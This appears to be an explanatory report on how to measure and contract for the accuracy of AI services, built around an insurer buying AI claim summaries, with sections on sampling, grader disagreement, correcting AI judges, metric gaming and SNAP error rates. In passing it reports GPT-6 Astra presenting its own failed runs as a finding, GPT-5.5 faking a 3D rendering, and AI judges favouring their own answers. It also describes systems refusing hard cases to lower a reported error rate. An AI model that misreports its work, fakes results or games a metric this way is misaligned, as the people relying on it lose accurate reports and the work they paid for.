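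The tables are based on an *acceptable quality level*, or AQL, which is roughly the worst average defect rate the buyer considers satisfactory over a run of batches. A supplier whose defect rate equals the AQL should have most of its batches accepted. The AQL therefore mainly protects the supplier, though it is easy to misread as a limit on the defect rate the buyer will receive. Allowing 10 errors in 500 would suit an AQL of about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate nearly always passes, but the first table shows that systems with a 2% error rate often pass too.

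Critics also thought that a permitted defect rate made customers and suppliers complacent. The 1999 *Quality Digest* article *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* complained that both relaxed once a batch passed. When a batch failed, they explained the failure as a statistical fluke and the customer bought the goods anyway, even though a small fault in a $5 part could bring down a $5 million system.

By then the US Defense Department had changed its approach with a replacement standard, MIL-STD-1916 (April 1996), which encourages suppliers to propose ways of preventing defects instead of using prescribed sampling. Its scope statement, reproduced on EverySpec, rejects an atmosphere in which "acceptable quality levels are the contractually sufficient goals".

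The sampling plans that critics preferred accept a batch only if the sample contains no defects. Another article in Quality Digest warned against assuming that this is much safer for the buyer, and the arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose the insurer checks 50 summaries and demands zero errors. A system with a true error rate of 3% would pass 22% of the time, twice as often as under the rule that allows 10 errors in 500. Demanding zero errors in 149 summaries would give the insurer proper protection, but a system with a true error rate of 1% would then pass only 22% of the time, half as often as under the rule that allows 4 errors in 500.

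For ordinary AI errors, requiring a sample with no errors seems a poor idea. A system with a 1% error rate would pass a 500-case test less than once in a hundred attempts, and the vendor may not know how to remove the remaining errors. The rule makes more sense for severe failures, where the hard part is proving a very low rate. The complaint about complacency still applies, because a vendor that gains nothing by moving from 2% to 1% will probably spend its money elsewhere. One inexpensive response is to require the vendor to explain every error in the sample, and fix the cause where it can, even when the sample passes.

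### Repeated tests, clustered errors and small groups

Most contracts test more than once. If the insurer applies the 10-error rule every month, a system with a true error rate of exactly 2% will fail about five months in twelve. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's template lets the buyer cancel after two failed periods in a row. The insurer would gain that right within a year about 81% of the time, even though the system's true error rate never exceeded the agreed rate.

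Repeated testing can also hurt the buyer. Under the 4-error rule, a system with a 2% error rate has only a 3% chance of passing any one test. If the vendor may retake the test until the system passes, the chance of at least one pass in twelve attempts is 29%.

The contract should therefore say how many tests there will be and which of them determine payment. A simple option is to treat monthly results as warnings and base payment on quarterly results. Combining three monthly samples of 500 gives 1,500 cases, which raises the chance that a system with a 1% error rate passes the strict rule from 44% to 92%. But a bad system can then run for three months before the vendor pays anything. Some tests remain valid however often someone looks at the data, and these can also be used to set payment.

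The calculations so far assume that errors occur independently. Now suppose the insurer saves time by drawing 50 batches of 10 claims, each batch from one repair garage, and that the system either always reads a given garage's form correctly or always misreads it. Ten summaries from one garage then contain no more information than one, so the insurer has in effect checked 50 cases. A system that misreads the forms of 2% of garages would satisfy the 4-error rule 36% of the time instead of 3%.

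Real clusters are rarely so extreme. The usual approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. With batches of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the 500 summaries provide about as much information as 135 independent ones.

Drawing 500 individual claims at random from the whole month solves this problem for that month's error rate. It gives much less assurance about the next month's rate, because one large garage may start using a new form.

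Small groups need their own samples. Suppose 5% of the insurer's claims are in Spanish, and the system gets 10% of their summaries wrong but only 1.5% of the others. Its overall error rate is about 1.9%, which is within the limit. A random sample of 500 will include about 25 Spanish claims, and there is a 7% chance that all 25 summaries will be right. Even if they are, the upper bound on the error rate for Spanish claims will be 11%. Under the European model clauses, suppliers are asked to document accuracy for specific groups of people, but a buyer could learn very little from a figure based on 25 cases.

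If Spanish claims matter to the insurer, it can draw several hundred of them separately. It then has to weight them back to 5% when it calculates the overall rate, or the extra Spanish cases will make the system look worse than it is. It is better to choose a few such groups before signing and draw enough cases from each, because every added test gives a satisfactory system another chance to fail by luck. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of failing a satisfactory system, there is a 40% chance that it will fail at least one.

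### When human graders disagree

All these figures also assume that the grader recognises an error when there is one. Graders often disagree.

In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), expert graders answered the same detailed questions about each of an AI system's plans for analyzing health data, and agreed with one another 82.2% of the time. Judging an analysis plan is probably harder than comparing a claim summary with its file. But if the insurer's graders disagreed on 18% of summaries, their disagreements would be nine times as common as the errors the contract permits.

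A high rate of agreement between graders isn't necessarily reassuring, because errors are rare. Two graders who each flagged 2% of the summaries at random would agree on about 96% of them. The relevant measure is how often they agree on the summaries that at least one of them flagged.

Suppose two people grade the 500 summaries separately. Anna flags 12, Ben flags 11, and 6 summaries are on both lists. They agree on 489 of the 500, or 98%, but on only 6 of the 17 that at least one of them flagged. Under the 10-error rule, the vendor passes if only those 6 count as errors and fails if all 17 do, so the result depends on whoever settles the 11 disputed summaries.

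That person should be independent of both parties, or at least acceptable to both, and should not know who flagged what. Anna and Ben shouldn't see each other's marks. If the system sorts cases, they shouldn't see its answer before giving their own, since a tired grader is likely to go along with it. If it writes summaries, they have to read the output, but they don't need to know which vendor or version produced it. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends written marking criteria with examples, a procedure for disagreements, and an occasional blind overlap, in which two people unknowingly grade the same cases. The overlap takes less work than grading everything twice, and it should show whether a grader has become more lenient since the last test.

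Settling disagreements does not find errors that both graders missed. If all 17 flagged summaries are wrong, Anna caught 6 of the 11 errors that Ben caught. If she caught the same share of all the errors, she found 12 of about 22, which leaves about 5 that neither grader caught. The estimate is rough and probably low, because an error that is hard for Anna to spot is likely to be hard for Ben too. A third person can check it by rereading some of the summaries that both passed.

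Some errors only become visible later. A claim that looked honest in March may turn out in September to have been fraudulent. One workable arrangement is to grade a sample provisionally after 30 days, grade it again after six months, and settle the difference with a payment. The insurer has to follow up the claims its system let through as carefully as the ones the system flagged. Otherwise undiscovered misses will inflate the system's score, as they probably did in New York.

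### Correcting an AI grader

AI models can grade all 10,000 summaries for much less than a person would charge to grade 500. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat an AI grader's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes, such as asking it to grade the same case several times.

Suppose an AI grader catches 80% of the bad summaries (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of the good ones (its specificity), so it wrongly flags the other 3%. If 195 of the 10,000 summaries are bad, it flags 156 of them, along with 294 of the 9,805 good ones. It reports 450 errors, or 4.5%, although the true rate is 1.95% and the vendor is within the limit.

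When the parties know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.045 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.015 / 0.77, which is about 1.95%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. In simulations with 1,000 AI-graded answers and 200 that humans had also graded, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw AI grades almost never did.

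The correction can also work against the vendor by raising the measured error rate. If a lenient grader catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of good outputs, a system with a true error rate of 3% would have a measured rate of about 1.7% before correction.

When errors are rare, the formula's result is very sensitive to the rate of wrong flags. If the first grader wrongly flags 2.5% of good summaries instead of 3%, the same 4.5% reading implies a true rate of 2.6%, and at 3.5% it implies 1.3%. A difference of half a percentage point can therefore change whether the vendor is found in breach. To measure the wrong-flag rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to grade about 4,500 good summaries.

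Grading that many by hand would defeat the purpose of the AI grader. Suppose people grade 1,000 random summaries and use the results to correct the AI's verdicts on all 10,000. With the formula that Lee and colleagues use, the estimate of 1.95% has a margin of roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. If the insurer used only the 1,000 human grades, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

Lee and colleagues found something similar on real data. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, none of the seven AI graders they tested would have given a more precise result than having people grade the answers directly with the same effort. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to help.

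*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into an acceptance rule. It converts the contractual limit into the error rate that the AI grader would report for a system exactly at that limit, which is about 4.5% for a 2% limit and this grader. It then lowers that cutoff to allow for uncertainty about both the sample and the grader. The vendor passes only if the AI-reported rate is below the lowered cutoff, which keeps the buyer's risk near the agreed level even with few human grades. However, the lowered cutoff also makes a vendor with a good system more likely to fail.

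They also derive a condition for when this beats using the human grades alone. The insurer's grader falls well short of that condition when the true error rate is near 2%. Even if it still caught 80% of errors, it would have to cut its wrong flags from 3% to below about 0.9%. Their method looks more promising for higher tolerances, such as the 25% limit in their main simulation, where a few wrong flags matter much less. They warn that their approximations may be less reliable when failures are rare, and they advise choosing between AI graders on data separate from the official test.

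*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine human and AI grades. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that combines a small sample with known answers and predictions on a much larger one. Suppose the AI flags 4.5% of the 10,000 summaries as errors. People grade a random 1,000 of them and find 20 errors, where the AI flagged 46. The AI's rate on that sample was 2.6 percentage points too high, so the estimated error rate for the month is 4.5% − 2.6%, or 1.9%.

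A newer version, PPI++, gives the AI's grades less weight when they are less informative. Even if this AI graded an unlimited number of summaries, adding its grades to the 1,000 human grades would only make the estimate about as precise as 1,360 human grades alone.

The methods depend on different things staying constant. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the human-graded sample comes from a period with a different error rate, whereas the older formula still works as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity don't change. But they may well change when the vendor updates its model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions and calculated sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each, which is the denominator of the correction formula.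 It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on the answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using a single correction for both models led to the wrong one being identified as more accurate, with high confidence.

So the insurer shouldn't reuse last year's measurements of its grader after a model update. If people grade a fresh random sample from each test period, the insurer can use either method, but prediction-powered inference is probably the better choice because it works better with a poor grader.

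### Graders that prefer their own work

A vendor may offer to supply the AI grader, often a version of the model that did the work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not count as biased for ranking a good answer highly. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average, so hiding the names does not remove the bias. Revealing them reduced it by only about 0.09 places.

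The models had to produce a ranking with no ties, which may have turned slight preferences into differences of a full rank. Pass-or-fail grading could be fairer, but Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work by Pombal and others in which the bias persisted even with lists of yes-or-no criteria.

More capable models don't seem less prone to self-preference, the tendency to favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. Using a different model from the same developer may not help either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that found favouritism within model families, but notes that simple comparisons can make better work look like bias.

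Besides favouring its own work, a grader may share the worker's blind spots. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models it tried met the standard it expects of its employees. A model that can't meet a standard may also fail to notice when another model falls short of it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round of the tests, describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that read only the final report might well have accepted it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives another example, a 3D rendering faked by GPT-5.5,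 which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. So the insurer's grader needs the claim file as well as the summary.

Some AI graders hand over low-confidence cases instead of grading them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-graded examples to set the confidence threshold, so that the error rate among the verdicts the grader gives stays below a chosen limit. To be useful, that limit must be far lower than the contract's tolerance, because if 2% of the summaries are bad, a grader that approves every one is wrong only 2% of the time.

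The insurer can avoid most of these difficulties by using the AI to choose which summaries staff read, and having staff decide which contain errors. In the example, the AI flags 450 summaries. Staff read all of them and confirm 156 errors. They also read 500 drawn at random from the 9,550 that the AI passed, and find, say, 2 more. Scaled up to all 9,550, those 2 represent about 38 errors, which brings the month's estimated total to 194, or 1.9%. Estimates made this way would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.45 if staff read 950 summaries at random. Staff would also find 158 errors to correct, compared with about 19 in a random 950.

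A biased grader does much less damage in this arrangement. If it passes too many of its own mistakes, they remain among the 9,550, where the random sample can still catch them, so the estimate becomes less precise but not biased in the vendor's favour. However, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases, because each error that staff find among the 500 adds about 19 to the month's total. The acceptance rule therefore needs a confidence bound for that part of the sample, and the two sides can expect to argue over each of those errors.

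## How can a vendor meet the target without serving the buyer?

The insurer can use a random sample and independent graders to find out how many claim summaries contain a false statement. It also wants complete summaries and a system that can handle messy claims, but the contract doesn't tie payment to either. A vendor that loses fees over its error rate will lower that rate in the cheapest way it can, which may not help the insurer.

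This is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). A low error rate is decent evidence of a careful vendor until the buyer starts paying for it. Careless vendors then have a reason to get a low rate too, and the buyer learns less from it.

### Rewarding one task out of two

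*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how strongly to reward performance when a buyer can measure only part of what it wants. Its main example is paying teachers by test scores, which may lead them to neglect pupils' curiosity and ability to write clearly. It also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

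In the insurer's version, the vendor divides its effort between accuracy on ordinary claims (t₁), which the test measures, and care on hard claims (t₂), which nobody measures. The insurer's benefit B and the vendor's cost C both depend on t₁ and t₂. The test score is t₁ plus random noise with variance σ². The vendor receives a fixed fee plus a reward of α per point of score, and chooses the efforts that suit it best. It dislikes risk to a degree r, while the insurer is indifferent to risk. If the vendor does some of each task, the reward that gives the two parties the largest combined gain is:

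α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the insurer's benefits from one more unit of effort on each task. The other terms describe how the cost of each task changes as the vendor does more of that task or the other. The important term is C₁₂/C₂₂, the amount of care the vendor gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

Suppose the test has no noise, so the denominator equals 1, and a unit of either kind of effort is worth $10 to the insurer. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best reward is $10. If each extra unit of measured effort displaces 0.8 units of care, the best reward falls to 10 − 0.8 × 10, or $2. If care is worth $15 a unit, the formula gives 10 − 0.8 × 15, or −$2, and the insurer does better with no reward. Noise in the test reduces the reward further, because the vendor wants compensation for the risk of losing money through bad luck.

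Work on one task can also make the other easier. If better software for reading scanned forms improves the handling of both ordinary and hard claims, C₁₂ may be negative, and the best reward is then higher than it would be for independent tasks.

A bonus for one task can reduce the total value of a vendor's work if the vendor doesn't mind how its effort is divided. Say the vendor's engineers will put in 10 weeks a quarter for a fixed fee, split however the insurer likes between two tasks, and n weeks on either task are worth $60,000 × √n to the insurer. Five weeks on each produce about $268,000 of value. If the insurer then adds a bonus for the test score and the engineers work 12 weeks, all on ordinary claims, the value falls to about $208,000, although they are working 20% more. Even a tiny bonus would move all the effort to the measured task, and the insurer would need 20 weeks of work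 on that task to get back to $268,000.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, though delays make homeowners miserable. A builder on a deadline bonus would skimp on workmanship that the homeowner can't judge. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can offer deadline bonuses.

An AI vendor may not behave like the builder. Fixed pay works in the model only because the agent will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems plausible for a vendor that needs the renewal or a good reference. If the insurer can't easily switch vendors, the vendor may neglect both tasks, and even a poorly chosen reward could help. The case for weak rewards is strongest when the unmeasured work matters a lot and needs the same engineers as the measured work, and the vendor has other reasons to do it.

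The insurer can also split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. The insurer could pay the vendor by results for ordinary claims and leave the hard ones to salaried staff, but someone other than the vendor should decide which claims are hard.

### Refused cases and uncounted errors

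Suppose that of every 1,000 claims, 900 are easy and 100 are hard. The system gets 0.6% of the easy summaries wrong and 15% of the hard ones.

| | Summaries written | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system attempts everything | 1,000 | 5.4 + 15 = 20.4 | 2.04% |
| It refuses 4 hard claims | 996 | 19.8 | 1.99% |
| It refuses 50 hard claims | 950 | 12.9 | 1.36% |
| It refuses all 100 hard claims | 900 | 5.4 | 0.6% |

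The vendor is slightly over a 2% limit and can get under it by refusing four claims. Refusing all the hard ones would cut the reported error rate to less than a third of its current level, though the system would be no better at reading any claim. A general cap on refusals, such as the one in the Intellectual Property Owners Association's template, only partly prevents this. With a cap of 5%, the vendor could still refuse half of the hard claims and report an error rate of 1.36%.

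The insurer may also want the system to send hard claims to a person. Suppose each returned claim costs $20 in staff time and staff make no mistakes. Refusing all 100 hard claims then costs $2,000 and avoids 15 errors. If a false summary costs the insurer $100 on average, avoiding those errors saves only $1,500, less than the staff time costs, but at $500 per error it saves $7,500. The parties can agree on this trade-off in advance. To check the vendor's use of refusals, the insurer can count them separately for easy and hard claims and have the system attempt a random sample of the claims it refused. If almost all of those summaries are right, the system is refusing too much.

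A vendor can also replace errors the contract counts with errors it doesn't count, such as false alarms in New York's ShotSpotter contract. The insurer's contract penalises false statements but not omissions, so the vendor can make the summaries shorter and vaguer. "The claimant injured her left wrist in March" could be wrong in three places, while "the claimant reports an injury" is nearly always true but not much use. The insurer can catch this by occasionally measuring things that don't affect payment, such as the average length of summaries or how often staff have to open the original file.

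### Known tests and private test runs

If the vendor knows which 1,000 old claims make up the validation set, it can tune the system to get those claims right. The crudest form of this is *contamination*, where the test cases and their answers end up in the model's training data. The score then partly reflects memorized answers, and the system will do worse on new claims in live use.

A vendor can raise its score by training on questions similar to those in the test, even without seeing the test questions themselves. Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data brought little benefit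 on other tasks.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing on Chatbot Arena. Its analysis of about two million votes on 243 models found that some companies tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when the versions are equally good, because the highest score usually owes something to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, though these trials used Cohere's own models.

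LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It added that any company may test as many versions as it likes, capacity permitting. The point about noise is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can discard its unlucky scores benefits from noise. Each copy's score had a margin of about 20 points either way. By a rough calculation, the best of 20 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

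The size of the advantage is uncertain. The body of Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions, and reports negligible differences among 50 identical copies. Real versions aren't identical, though, so a company that tests 27 of them probably gains from both luck and actual differences in how much voters like them.

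In a contract, private runs let the vendor in effect retake the test until its system passes. A system with a true error rate of 3% usually fails the 10-error rule, but after 20 private runs, each on new cases, the vendor would have about a 90% chance of at least one pass. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit the number of private versions. An insurer can't see runs on the vendor's own computers, but it can have the vendor name its final version first and then test that version once on fresh cases, so that luck in the earlier runs doesn't carry over.

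### How American states lowered their error rates

For decades, the US food assistance programme, SNAP, has tied financial rewards and penalties to states' error rates. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies and for how much. A state's *payment error rate* is the value of its overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. Each state reviews a random sample of its own cases, and a federal agency rechecks some of them. This resembles a contract in which the vendor grades its own work and the buyer checks some of the grades.

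In its 2015 audit *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General calculated that since 2004 the government had paid more than $220 million in bonuses to states with the lowest or most improved error rates, and imposed almost $27 million in penalties. Seven of the eight states the auditors visited had hired consultants to help with their error rates. Those states' reported rates fell by 55% on average from the year before they hired the consultants to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%.

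The consultants mostly trained the reviewers who were supposed to find mistakes, rather than the caseworkers who made them. In one case a reviewer found that a household had received $164 too much. A review committee that included the consultant suggested averaging the household's child support over a longer period than usual and asking about childcare costs that the household hadn't reported. That reduced the recorded error to $84. Federal policy prohibited reviewers from looking for new deductions to offset an error.

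Rechecking only the cases marked as errors can bias the error count downward, even if every correction is right. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 cases, 60 of which contain errors. The reviewer misses 10 of the errors and wrongly marks 10 good cases as bad, so 60 cases are marked. A committee then rechecks those 60 and clears the 10 good ones. The state reports 50 errors when there are 60. In an AI contract, a vendor gets the same advantage if it may appeal every error while nobody rechecks the passes. The insurer can prevent this by sending the final grader a random mixture of passes and errors, without saying which is which.

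The federal agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had reviewed only 140 cases and hadn't documented other possible reasons for the falls in error rates. The auditors answered that they had chosen the cases at random and found no evidence that training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. Another reason for caution is that a state is most likely to hire a consultant after a bad year, and the next year would often be better anyway. That might explain Nebraska's fall from 5.60% to 4.45%, but it hardly explains Wisconsin's.

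Virginia and Wisconsin later admitted biasing their reviews. According to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, Virginia trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct. If they couldn't, they were to find a reason to drop the case from the sample, which works like refusing a hard claim. Reviewers who objected faced threats of dismissal and lost their right to work from home. The Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* describes how Wisconsin discouraged some families from cooperating so that it could drop their cases, and asked others leading questions. Both states had received three years of bonuses they didn't deserve.

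In 2019 the consultant both states had used paid $751,571 to settle the government's claims. The Department of Justice's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability* notes that the claims were allegations, with no finding of liability. When Mississippi had to return $5 million because of the same consultant's advice, the Northside Sun, a local newspaper, reported that six other states had already paid back $41 million.

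In 2013 the government celebrated a national SNAP payment error rate of 3.2%, the lowest ever. For 2015 it published no national rate because it couldn't validate the data from 42 of the 53 state agencies, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*.

Part of the earlier decline also came from official changes to what counted as an error. In 2012 USDA raised the limit below which it ignored errors from $25 to $50, so the error rate could fall even if payments stayed the same. Reporting rules have a similar effect. Code for America's *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) explains that a change in a family's income after approval counts as an error only if the family had to report it. A state that asks for fewer reports will therefore record fewer errors. Families also have less paperwork, so this isn't necessarily gaming, but the lower rate doesn't mean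 that payments match incomes any better.

### Penalties with thresholds

A law passed in July 2025 made a high error rate far more expensive for states. From October 2027, they will have to pay part of SNAP benefits themselves, according to the error-rate bands below. The state counts come from Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026).

| Error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | States in this band in fiscal 2025 |
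|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Nothing | 9 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | Nothing for at least the first year | 6, and Washington, D.C. |

The national rate was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments, USDA (2026) announced in June.

Under the bands, states with nearly identical error rates can owe very different amounts. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from CBPP, a think tank that opposes the law, lists what each state would owe at its 2024 error rate. Colorado, at 9.97%, would pay about $130 million a year. An increase of 0.03 percentage points would put it in the next band and add about $65 million. A state that improved from 9.9% to 8.1% would save nothing. The error rates are also estimates from small samples, and Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026)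 find that a state's share will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone.

The last row reflects the extra time Congress gave the states with the worst error rates. In the first year, a state at 13% pays 15% of the cost of its benefits, while a state at 14% pays nothing. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that Alaska, whose rate is over 23%, is one of the states that gain from the delay. CBPP notes that critics worry the delay could tempt some states to make more errors for a while.

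An AI contract with a single 2% limit has a milder version of the same problem, since a vendor just inside the limit has little reason to keep improving the system. A run of results just under the limit, such as 1.8%, 1.9% and 1.9%, is weak evidence that the vendor has stopped trying, because that may be how good the system is. The evidence is stronger if the same known fault also turns up in test after test.

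The new law also makes an old gap in the measure more important. If a state wrongly turns away an eligible family, the error rate doesn't count the mistake. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, reports that states are demanding more proof from applicants and making families renew more often. These steps may prevent wrong payments, but they also make eligible families with complicated circumstances more likely to give up. That affects the error rate in the same way as refusing a hard claim.

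SNAP enrolment fell by 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, while unemployment rose slightly, according to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026). The same law also tightened the rules on who qualifies, so the fall doesn't show that states are turning away eligible people. Arizona offers stronger evidence. CBPP reports that enrolment there fell by about a quarter in four months, and by slightly more among children than among adults. The stricter work requirements apply to adults, so they probably don't explain the whole drop. To find out how much is due to wrongful refusals, officials would have to recheck a random sample of the families they rejected.

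On 3 December 2026 the National Governors Association and eight other groups representing states and local governments asked Congress to delay the penalties.

### When a better score is a real improvement

New Jersey's SNAP error rate fell from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year, a drop of 52%. The Debt Dispatch newsletter *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program's Broken Incentive Structure* suggests that closer work with county offices and extra quality checks may be responsible. But the drop is almost exactly as large as the average one that federal auditors blamed on biased reviews, so its size doesn't show whether New Jersey made fewer errors or only reported fewer. Treating every large improvement as evidence of cheating would leave states little reason to attempt one.

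An AI vendor might likewise study the insurer's test, find that handwritten forms cause a third of the errors, and fix the handwriting software. This tunes the system to the test, but it also does what the insurer hoped for. The Arena's operators defend private testing on similar grounds. In a statement reported by The Decoder, they argue that it is good if testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer. They have a point when a buyer's users make requests like those of Arena visitors, because training on Arena data made a model better at such requests. The insurer, whose staff need correct claim summaries, would have much less reason to pay for that improvement.

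Whether the gain is real for a particular buyer therefore depends on whether it appears in that buyer's own cases, and on what happened to everything outside the measure. Suppose the insurer's error rate on the known test falls from 4% to 1%. It then has independent graders check fresh live claims, and looks at how many claims the system returned to staff. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Errors on fresh live claims | Claims returned to staff | Most likely explanation |
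|---|---|---|
| From 4% to 1.2% | Steady at 3% | The system improved |
| From 4% to 3.8% | Steady at 3% | The vendor tuned it to the known test, or reported a lucky run |
| From 4% to 1.2% | From 3% to 12% | The system refuses more hard claims |

A sample of 500 live claims can distinguish the first two rows, since it would contain about 6 errors in one case and 19 in the other. The third row requires examining the claims the system returns, because they may be exactly the ones it used to get wrong.

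If the vendor's graders report 1.2% and the independent ones still find 4%, the reported improvement comes from the grading. The insurer should also have its graders count omissions in the same 500 summaries, at least once or twice a year, without tying any payment to the result. An honest vendor can support its claim by showing which change removed which errors. For the handwriting fix, errors should fall sharply on handwritten claims and barely on typed ones.

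## What do service-level agreements teach?

Cloud companies publish uptime clauses much like the one in the Intellectual Property Owners Association's template, and their engineers have written about what such clauses miss. A buyer can borrow parts of these clauses for an accuracy target, but an uptime clause copied unchanged would not cover wrong answers.

### How an uptime clause works

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out AI models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which was still on its website in August 2026, commits the company to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the service available. AWS divides each month into five-minute intervals and works out what share of the customer's requests succeeded in each. The month's uptime is the average of all the intervals. In a 30-day month, which has 43,200 minutes, the credits work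 out like this:

| Monthly uptime | Complete failure in 30 days | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | Up to 43.2 minutes | None |
| 99.0% to just under 99.9% | Up to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | Up to 36 hours | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

The credit comes off future bills. The customer receives it only if they request it by the end of the second billing cycle after the outage, list every interval with failures, and include logs that prove them.

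An interval in which the customer sent no requests counts as 100% available. Suppose the insurer runs its claim summaries on Bedrock in a one-hour batch every night, and one night every request fails. Twelve of the month's 8,640 five-minute intervals score zero, so uptime is 99.86% and the insurer gets a 10% credit. If its software instead gives up after five minutes and waits for the next night, only one interval scores zero. Uptime is 99.99% and the insurer gets no credit, though it lost the same night's work. It could protect itself by sending one small test request every five minutes until the service recovers, because an interval's weight doesn't depend on how many requests it contains.

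The clause excludes problems caused by events outside AWS's reasonable control, the customer's actions or equipment, or the customer's failure to follow AWS's technical guidelines. Those exclusions are easy to defend. Another exclusion covers "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", which seems to remove one of the more likely reasons for an AI service to fail.

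Wrong answers don't affect uptime. The clause counts a request as an error only if it returns the code 500, a standard signal that a web server has failed. A request that returns a summary with an invented injury still counts as successful, so a model could get every summary wrong for a month and have 100% uptime. Unless the main agreement provides otherwise, the credit is the customer's only remedy for "unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" to provide the service. AWS could therefore argue that a customer who received wrong answers has no claim.

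Even for outages, small differences in wording matter. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* counts time as downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail. If 4% of requests failed all month, a Gemini customer would have no counted downtime, while a Bedrock customer would have 96% uptime and a 25% credit. In *Meaningful Availability*, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), all of whom work at Google, criticize a similar threshold for Google's office software because it treats a failure rate of 5.1% the same as one of 99%.

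### Long outages, short outages and averages

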